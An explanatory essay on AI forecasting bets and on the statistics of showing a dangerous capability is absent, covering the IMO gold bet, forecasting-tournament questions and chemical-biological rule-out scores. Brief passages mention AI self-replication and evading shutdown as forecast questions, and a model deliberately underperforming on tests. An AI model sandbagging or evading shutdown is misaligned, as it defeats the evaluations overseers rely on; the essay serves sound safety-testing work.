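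The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. On each of two days, contestants get 4.5 hours to write proofs for three problems, and human graders give each proof up to seven points. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms of a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

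Christiano then wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind:

| Claim | Before | After a gold | After no gold (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a vast scale, arrives by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |
| AI takes off abruptly once it becomes powerful | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |

Christiano did not state the figures in the last column, but they follow from the others. His present forecast must equal the average of his forecasts after gold and after no gold, weighted by the chance of each. With an 8% chance of gold, four years without one should therefore have moved his forecast by less than two points.

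He also said that a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because AI mathematics had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in theorem proving. A silver or bronze medal would not change his view, since he gave those a chance of perhaps 20%.

### What a gold medal was worth

Christiano scored the bet in bits. When two people have given different probabilities to something that happens, the one who gave the higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between them. Taking the forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, a gold was worth this much to Yudkowsky:

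$$\log_2\frac{16}{8} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain:

$$\log_2\frac{92}{84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}$$

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so an observer who initially trusted the two men equally would favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%, after a gold. After no gold, the same observer would favour Christiano by only 52% to 48%. The shifts are unequal because both men thought a gold unlikely, so its absence would have surprised neither of them.

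Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit for a gold, and invited him to state a higher probability. That would have put more at stake on both sides:

| Yudkowsky's probability of gold | Yudkowsky's gain from a gold | Christiano's gain from no gold |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1.0 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | 1.9 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 50% | 2.6 bits | 0.88 bits |

Yudkowsky did not raise his number, and Christiano treated it as a flat 16%.

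The result could not refute either view, because neither man had called a gold medal impossible or certain. Christiano had given it an 8% chance, and events with that probability happen about one time in twelve. If he had said 0.1%, the same medal would have favored Yudkowsky's view by more than seven bits, enough to turn even odds into 160 to one. Refutation in Popper's sense is the extreme case, where the losing side had given the event zero probability and the score becomes infinite.

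The bet was also a slow way to find out who was right. Each man could expect to gain about a twentieth of a bit by his own probabilities, so either would have needed 20 or more independent bets of this kind to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano acknowledged that such updates were slow and wished they had more bets.

One commenter thought even a doubling was far too much, because neither man had spent long on the question and the result would mainly compare two quick guesses. The commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's odds by only about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling to a footnote. The arithmetic is right for the two forecasts, but how much the result should count for or against the broader theories depends on how closely each forecast followed from its theory, which neither man had spelled out.

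### A rule for choosing the hardest problem

Christiano was more confident about the hardest problems than about medals, because he thought machines would fail on unusual problems that needed a fresh idea. He would have liked to pick the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. The rule was to use problem 6, but to switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

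Because of the bet's details, the 2024 results did not count as Christiano's 4% event. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language a computer can check, solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant managed. Together with a companion system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes problem 6 as algebra and problem 3 as combinatorics, so the second exception applied and the rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. Google had also let the system work for several days, so a solution to problem 3 would have counted only if it came within the time limit.

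The rule worked well that year. A human solution to problem 6 builds up general properties of a function, but AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case proof. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looked like it. Problem 3 seemed to have no such shortcut.

The bet could have worked less well in other years. In the discussion of the bet, one commenter pointed out that a computer with the right tool could prove problem 3 from 2005 in one line, since the committee does not choose problems for their difficulty to machines. The commenter therefore thought an AI was more likely to solve the "hardest problem" than to win a gold medal. Another, who had been on the jury of a similar contest, also thought Christiano had put the two probabilities too close together, but because the hardest problem could be much harder for an AI than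 winning gold. In 2015, a specialised AI might have scored 35 points on the five easiest problems without coming close to solving problem 6, which was on combinatorics.

Christiano accepted much of this. He wrote that with four contests, one would probably be quite easy for machines, and that possibility accounted for most of his 8%.

### How the bet came out

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental language models had solved the same five of the six problems. Each scored 35 of 42 points, just enough for gold. Manifold, a prediction site where people had been betting on the same question, settled it as a yes. Christiano confirmed the result, and Yudkowsky won his bit.

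The event to which Christiano gave a 4% probability did not happen. Problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so problem 6 was the one that counted under the rule, and both models failed to solve it. Nobody earned credit for this because Yudkowsky had not given a probability. If he had said 8%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits.

A bet between two people also shows only which of them did better. One bettor on Manifold reported pushing the market's estimate down from 58% to 40%, and one participant in the discussion believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. A forecaster who stuck to 40% would have scored 1.3 bits better than Yudkowsky and 2.3 bits better than Christiano.

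More importantly, the bet tested how soon AI would reach a certain level, whereas the original disagreement was about whether it would get there smoothly or in a jump. Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025 could be two points on a steep but smooth curve. To test for a jump, the two men would have needed a condition on how much AI improved between consecutive contests, such as going from at most one solved problem to five. After the result, one commenter admitted to having lost track of what the original disagreement was.

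### Epoch AI's reading before and after

Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI warned that medals were a "fickle metric" because the cut-off for a gold depends on how well human contestants do, and humans and machines find different problems hard. If AlphaProof won gold by grinding through problems that needed little creativity, researchers would learn almost nothing new. A gold for a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, but the most interesting result would be a creative solution.

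Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, provided that Google released its score, but only a 5% chance of showing impressive creativity. It gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, which are usually the hardest. It said that solving either of those problems would be at least a leap forward in writing proofs.

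Two language models then solved problem 3, so the 5% event had happened. Yet in August, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the gold medals said little about progress in what AI could do. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team:

| Problem | Subject | Chen's difficulty rating | Solved by the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
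| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 it had only one hard problem, which Chen put in a class he calls "brutal". Only one other contest since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. The results therefore placed the models somewhere between medium and brutal, where AI already was. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 in a US contest, and AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 Olympiad, rated 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already public, solved problem 3 when testers allowed it four attempts, each the draft it judged best out of 32.

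The experimental models' reliability impressed Epoch AI. The models had one submission per problem, and their five proofs had no logical gaps. Ordinary written proofs are hard to check automatically, so such reliability could matter in other fields where experts recognise a good answer but a computer cannot verify it.

The later verdict is reasonable, and it partly follows from the earlier warning that everything would depend on the particular problems. But it also explains away a forecast that failed as written. Anyone who had given the 5% event a 20% chance would have outscored Epoch AI by two bits, twice what Yudkowsky gained from the whole bet. Like Christiano's rule, the forecast used a problem's position on the paper to stand for its difficulty. Epoch AI already knew Chen's ratings of earlier contests, so it could have specified "a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher". Only problem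 6 would have qualified in 2025, and the forecast would have held without reinterpretation.

AI has since moved far beyond school contests, and by late 2026 it was solving well-known open problems in research mathematics.

### Which results would change people's minds

Others also expected a gold to take longer, as Christiano did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a 2022 tournament, experts predicted an AI would first win one in 2030, and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) predicted 2035. The tournament's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, also found a much larger disagreement about whether AI would wipe out humanity. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI and asked them to find questions, most to be settled by 2030, whose answers would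 change their minds.

The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. For each candidate question, they estimated the chance of a yes and what they would then believe about catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve their forecast:

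$$V = P(C)\,D(u_1, u) + \bigl(1 - P(C)\bigr)\,D(u_0, u)$$

$P(C)$ is the chance of a yes, $u$ is the present forecast of catastrophe, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ are the forecasts after a yes and a no. $D$ measures the size of a change of mind:

$$D(q, u) = q\log_2\frac{q}{u} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-u}$$

In one example, Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The question is worth 0.015 bits to her. Knowing whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.72 bits, so the question has about 2% of the maximum value. That is low, but comparable to the best questions in the study.

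Under the same formula and Christiano's own figures, the Olympiad question in his bet had about 0.8% of the maximum value for his forecast of transformative AI by 2040, and about 1.3% for his forecast of an abrupt takeoff.

These were among the highest-ranked questions to be settled by 2030:

| Group | Question | Share of maximum value (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Will superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from AI reach 5%? | 1.15% |
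| Sceptics | Will top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 0.45% |
| Worried | Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe? | 2.43% |
| Worried | Will two major powers be at war for at least a year, after declaring it officially? | 2.04% |
| Worried | Will METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% |

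Each group's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Christiano was one of the five named researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took such a change as a sign that strong new evidence had appeared. That makes sense for a forecaster, but it doesn't help someone designing a test, who needs to know what the evidence would be. Many questions about capabilities and the economy did poorly. For example, the question of whether US growth would average 4% a year had no value to the median member of either group.

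Of the available questions, the METR question reduced the expected disagreement between the groups the most. In a typical pair, a sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2% and a worried participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. A yes answer would widen the gap to about 30 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. A no answer would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than the original. That percentage comes from their logarithmic measure, and weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7 points.

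Probability theory limits how much any near-term question can be expected to change a forecast. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it above 1%, because possible future forecasts must average out to the present one. And if both sides agreed that a single likely event would settle the question, they would already disagree less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the study brought little agreement. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Several of those who lowered their forecasts said they did so partly because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI.

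That last detail suggests people may not know what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues note that worried participants often said new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet some changed them because of political attention. The answers also depended on how long people thought. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their forecast without the disasters.

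The rankings were also noisy because each group had only 11 people. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly redrew the groups at random from the same participants, a few questions stayed near the top, but much of the order below them, especially among the sceptics, could have been due to chance. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, had similar goals and methods. It used interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 new questions. The experts' questions were about nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms.

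One of the 2023 questions was whether AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about whole numbers) or to an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The sceptics' median forecast was 20% and the worried group's was 10%, so a yes would favour the sceptics by one bit, the same margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. But the question had no value of information to the median sceptic, and the median worried participant expected to be slightly less worried after a yes than after a no.

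## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent

The Olympiad bet ended with a success, and one success is enough to show that an ability exists. A developer who wants to release a model often has to argue instead that the model can't do a dangerous task, because it failed in all of many attempts. The strength of that argument depends first on the number of attempts.

### What a clean run excludes

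Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that a clean run leaves plausible, testers set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

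| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail every attempt in about one out of twenty tests of 299 attempts each. No number of failures can prove that the success rate is zero, so testers have to say which rate they want to rule out. That rate should depend on how many tries a user would get. Over 100 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

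Attempts at long tasks are expensive, so testers often make only a few. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against small company networks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one such simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved until a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If an earlier checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, that would have ruled out only success rates above 26% (at 95% confidence), and only for that checkpoint.

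### Fixing the rate and the number of successes allowed

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi frame the problem as a one-sided test. Before the run, testers choose a success rate $p_0$ high enough to matter. They assume the presence claim, that the model succeeds at a rate of at least $p_0$, and reject it only if the number of successes is low enough.

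Here a false refutation means concluding that the ability is absent when the true success rate is $p_0$ or more, and a false survival means keeping the claim that it is present when the true rate is below $p_0$. The test's power is the chance that it avoids a false survival, which depends on how far the true rate is below $p_0$.

A rule that allows no successes needs the fewest attempts but has low power. The table shows the effect of allowing more. In every row $p_0$ is 1%, and a model with exactly that success rate would pass at most 5% of the time.

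| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Power if the true rate is 0.3% | Power if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% | 92% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 90% | 99.9% |

Even with three successes, the test can support the claim that the success rate is below 1%, but not that the dangerous ability is absent. If a single success would be a disaster, the testers should either set $p_0$ much lower or stop using rates and treat any confirmed success as proof that the ability is present.

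Testers also can't choose the row after seeing the results. Suppose they plan 299 attempts, see one success, and decide to continue to 473 attempts and allow one success. Each rule has an error rate of 5% when used alone, but testers who combine them this way would wrongly clear a model with a true success rate of 1% about 7.6% of the time.

### Stopping early

There is a legitimate way to check the results as they come in. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of the evidence for a low rate $p_1$ against the rate of concern $p_0$. Each failure adds $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ to the total, and each success adds $\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$, which is negative. Testing stops when the total reaches either of two boundaries, which Barón (2026) gives as:

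$$\text{upper} = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

$\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false refutation, and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of a false survival. If $p_0$ is 1%, $p_1$ is 0.1%, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 5%, the boundaries are 2.94 and −2.94. Each failure adds 0.009 to the total and each success subtracts 2.3, so one success cancels about 254 failures. If a model never succeeds, the total reaches the upper boundary after 326 attempts, and testers declare the ability absent at the 1% rate. If it succeeds once, reaching that boundary takes 580 failures. Two successes within the first 185 attempts take the total past the lower boundary, and the claim that the ability is present stands.

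A test of fixed length would need 628 attempts, with two successes allowed, to keep both error rates within 5%. The sequential test would take a little over 400 on average for a model with a true rate of 0.1%, about a third fewer. The reduction depends on the rates and error limits chosen, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The sequential test can run long if the true rate lies between $p_1$ and $p_0$, so testers should also fix a maximum length and say what they will conclude if the test reaches it.

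### Testing many abilities at once

Developers rarely test for just one dangerous ability. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* shows that if each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. With 20 abilities, each test may have a false-refutation rate of only 0.25%, so excluding a 1% success rate takes 597 consecutive failures instead of 299, about twice as many for each ability.

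Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a less strict correction based on Simes's test. It ranks the results from the strongest evidence of absence to the weakest, and compares the second with twice the Bonferroni limit, the third with three times the limit, and so on. On its own, Simes's test can refute only the claim that the model has every ability on the list, so testers need an extension of it to draw a conclusion about each ability.

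A correction is needed if a developer publishes 20 separate statements of absence and wants all of them to be true. If the developer will release the model only when all 20 tests find absence, uncorrected tests are enough, because the test for any ability the model really has would have to wrongly find absence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. False survivals are then the bigger problem. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% for every ability. If each test allows one success in 473 attempts, the model passes all 20 only about 18% of the time. If each allows three successes in 773 attempts, it passes all 20 about 85% of the time.

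Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar conclusion about rare harms. Red-teaming means attacking a model with requests designed to bring out harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 such requests. A model that gives a harmful output 0.1% of the time would give none across the whole set in 59% of tests. Kaur also looked at nine documents in which developers disclosed their safety results, and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Readers need both numbers to calculate a bound on the rate.

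### Related questions count for less

All of these numbers assume independent attempts, but test designers often write several versions of one question, or ask several questions about one document. A model that fails the first is then more likely to fail the rest. The usual correction is the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions in a group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. With ten questions per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. A clean run of 299 questions then carries about as much information as 157 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. The testers would need about 568 questions to bring it back to 1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation for clean runs and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

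The loss of precision can be much larger in real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by passage, the standard error, which measures the random error in a score, was about three times as large. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the 9,622 questions provided little more precision than 1,000 independent ones would.

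Repeated attempts at the same task also form groups. Thirty tasks with ten attempts each make 300 attempts, but if the correlation within a task is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise in a model's answers, which repeated attempts average out, from the noise in the choice of questions, which they don't reduce. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, but even unlimited repetition cuts it by only two thirds. Testers who want to make a claim about a type of task should therefore add new tasks before adding more attempts at old ones. Repetition makes sense when the claim is about one specific task or target, such as a particular network.

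### Placing a cut-off on a percentage score

Many presence claims concern a score well above zero. If a model gets a share $s$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

At a score of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 questions and 2.5 for 400. Testers set the cut-off below the claimed score to keep noise from refuting a true claim. A model whose true score equals the claim will score more than 1.64 standard errors below it about 5% of the time, and more than 2.33 below it about 1% of the time. For a claim of "at least 50%" on a 400-question test, the corresponding cut-offs are 45.9% and 44.2%. The cut-off of 84 correct out of 200 in the accounts example came from the same calculation, with a 1% chance of refuting a true claim.

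The formula covers only some of the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The choice of prompt, settings and judge adds more noise. Messing points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) that this part of the error does not shrink as testers add questions, because every question shares the same prompt and judge. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error used to set the 45.9% cut-off were too small by that much, the real rate of false refutation would be between 16% and 26% instead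 of 5%. Testers can address this by running the test with several prompts and judges and setting the margin from the variation between them.

An AI judge can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a correction for tests meant to show that a model's rate of bad answers is below a tolerance. People mark a small sample of answers, which shows how often the judge catches a bad answer (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it flags a good one (its false positive rate, FPR). A tolerance of $a$ on the real rate then becomes this tolerance on the judge's count:

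$$a' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,a$$

If the judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, it will flag 5.9% of answers on average when 5% are bad. With a tolerance of 5% bad answers, the cut-off for the flagged rate must therefore be below 5.9% to allow for noise. For 2,000 judged answers and a human-marked sample of 100 bad and 400 good ones, the cut-off is about 4.5%. More than half of the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about the judge's false positive rate, so marking more answers by hand would help more than having the judge mark another 2,000.

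### How far a clean result should move an opinion

An upper bound does not say how strongly a clean run favours one view over another. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. If the model's rate is either $q_1$ (worrying) or $q_0$ (acceptable), a clean run of $n$ attempts gives:

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

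A clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying hypothesis by $\Lambda_0$. Kaur mainly compares a harm rate with half that rate, because developers often claim to have halved a harm. After 520 clean prompts, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

The strength of the evidence from a run of failures depends heavily on the choice of acceptable rate. 299 straight failures cut the odds of a 1% success rate by a factor of 20 when the alternative is a rate of zero, but by a factor of only 4.5 when the alternative is 0.5%. Kaur's figures are therefore somewhat demanding for anyone who thinks an ability is either present at a noticeable rate or absent.

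Kaur bases the required strength of evidence on how bad each error would be. If a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a run of only failed attempts has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. When the alternative is half the rate being tested, this takes 915 prompts for a rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

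If a capability appears rarely enough, testing for it takes more trials than anyone can run. Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible, and finds that below a rate of about one in 70,000, even a run with no successes would not halve the odds that the capability is present. A harm that rare can still matter, since a model that receives a million relevant requests would produce it about 14 times. Cheaper models will raise the limit for short prompts, but for agent tasks that run for hours it may be only a few dozen attempts. In such cases, Kaur advises against asking for bigger benchmarks and recommends saying openly which other evidence the safety argument relies on.

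### Positive controls and weak elicitation

A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than many repetitions of a weaker test. If a skilled red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would instead break the acceptable model 85% of the time, even five failed campaigns would reduce those odds by less. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the red-teamers adapt each prompt to the last reply.

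To learn the first of those percentages, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the ability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an earlier method that combined positive controls with comparisons where no real difference existed, to check for both missed effects and false ones. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), which proposes an audit for claims that an AI has gained a new capability, also relies on a positive control, not its own low score, to show that the audit can tell whether an ability is present. If the control fails as well, the tested model's failures are weak evidence about its ability. The test itself may be at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken.

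The control's result also has sampling error. If the control succeeds in all ten attempts, this shows with 95% confidence only that the test detects the ability at least 74% of the time. A control far stronger than the tested model can also make the test seem adequate when it isn't, since it may succeed without tools that a weaker model would need. A control just above the threshold is much more informative.

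Weak elicitation is different from noise because more trials do nothing to reduce it. Imagine a model that never finds a certain kind of software flaw unaided but finds it in 5% of attempts when it has a debugger. Ten thousand attempts without the debugger would give an impressive upper bound of 0.03%, and the bound would be correct for a model without a debugger. Anyone who gave the model one would find the ability within a few dozen attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, counts a paper's elicitation as inadequate if it meets any of three conditions:

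- It ran the model with no worked examples or at default effort, although a better set-up for that model family already existed.
- It tested a model capable of reasoning without reporting whether reasoning was switched on.
- It tested a model capable of using tools without reporting whether it had any.

The last two criteria concern reporting, so a paper can fail them even if its testers elicited the model well. But a reader who doesn't know whether the model had tools can't tell whether the failures support the claim that the capability is absent with tools or only without them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test establishes only a lower bound on ability, and that a model may do considerably better in real use. Repeating a test also doesn't correct for a model that deliberately performs below its ability.

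### When the result is undecided

A test with two cut-offs can leave a result undecided, instead of classifying every result as "present" or "absent" as a single cut-off does. In a 400-question test of the claim "at least 50%", 183 or fewer correct answers would refute the claim, and 217 or more would show that the true score is above 50%, each with an error of about 5%. Anything from 184 to 216 is undecided. A model whose true score is 40% will get 183 or fewer right 99% of the time, but one at 45% will do so only 64% of the time, and most of its other results will be undecided.

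A test can also be inconclusive when every attempt fails. If the success rate of concern is 1%, fifty failures in fifty attempts are not enough to rule it out, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with any rate up to 5.8%. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) recommends marking an inference as "unresolved" when the test evidence is missing or too imprecise, and stating what limits it. For a capability test, the testers should say whether the problem is too few attempts, a failed control, or a rate too low to measure.

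The developer should decide in advance what to do if the result is inconclusive. If noise is the problem, the plan can allow one extension of a fixed length, with cut-offs that account for the first look at the data. If the control failed, the testers have to repair the test and start again. While a dangerous ability remains undecided, the safer rule is to treat it as present and keep the safeguards on. This rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for a large test, whereas letting undecided models through would encourage small ones. If a company wants to advertise an ability, it has to show that the ability is present, so an inconclusive result means that it can't yet make the claim. Evaluators who use rule-out scores for biological and chemical risks also have to choose where to put the burden of proof.

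## Rule-out scores in chemical and biological evaluations

Developers cannot safely test whether a model would help someone make a weapon by letting someone try. Instead, they give the model an easier task that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, such as spotting mistakes in ordinary laboratory work. If the model scores below a certain level, called the rule-out score, they argue that it couldn't help someone make a weapon.

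A model that can't find the mistake in a written procedure is unlikely to guide a beginner through a real one, but a model that finds it may still fail at much else the beginner needs. A high score therefore doesn't settle whether the model can guide a beginner, unless the test is hard enough to support a rule-in score, above which the developer accepts that it can.

The argument also depends on elicitation. Companies train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so testers often use a "helpful-only" version without refusal training.

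### What the STREAM standard asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about these tests when they release a model. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. To meet two of the criteria, developers must in effect state what observations would refute their claims.

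For each individual test, a developer should state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them, and state whether it chose them before or after running the test.

The second concerns the overall verdict. The developer should state which results would have reversed it, and for full credit must also state whether it registered them beforehand, either in public or with a credible third party. In the standard's invented example, a company tells the UK and US government testing institutes before the run that it will move its model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five things happen:

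- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- At least 40% of attempts to get round its safeguards succeed.
- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs the stronger safeguards.

An outsider could apply most of this rule without asking the company what it meant. But it may not be a good rule, because a model that raised novices' performance by 80 points would stay in the lower tier if it met only one of the other four conditions.

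The standard would not penalise that, because it grades only the reporting, not the tests or the decisions based on them. As worded, a company that admits it registered nothing could still get full credit for the second criterion. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately kept the scope narrow and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### A cut-off at the novice baseline

The standard also gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Novices, people with at most an undergraduate science degree, average 60% on it. The company registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence for the ability and would lead to further tests. The company also has some doubt about the test's relevance, because about 30% of the questions cover techniques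 that most misuse would not involve.

This fixes a claim, a cut-off and a consequence, but leaves no margin for noise. Elsewhere the standard gives the example of a test with 48 questions, where the standard error at 60% is about 7 percentage points. A model whose true score is exactly 60% would fall below the cut-off 46% of the time, and one whose true score is 65% would fall below it about a fifth of the time. To exclude a true score of 60% at one-sided 95% confidence, the model would have to score about 48% or lower. An exact calculation is slightly stricter and allows at most 22 correct answers out of 48.

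Lowering the cut-off to 22 makes the test much less useful. A model whose true score is 50%, well below the novices' score, would get 22 or fewer questions right only a third of the time, and the rest of the time the result would be undecided. On a test with 400 questions, the cut-off would be about 56%, and the same model would almost always score below it.

The novices' 60% is also an estimate. In another of the standard's examples, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. If the novice baseline were equally uncertain, the cut-off on the 400-question test would have to drop from 56% to about 51%. Adding questions would not reduce this error, so the company would have to test more novices.

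### What company reports left out in 2025

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June post for AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that the leading companies rarely said what result would change their minds. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of four biology tests and scored close to the maximum on the fourth. Those scores can't rule out much, and OpenAI did not explain what other evidence showed that o3 was still short of the threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores.

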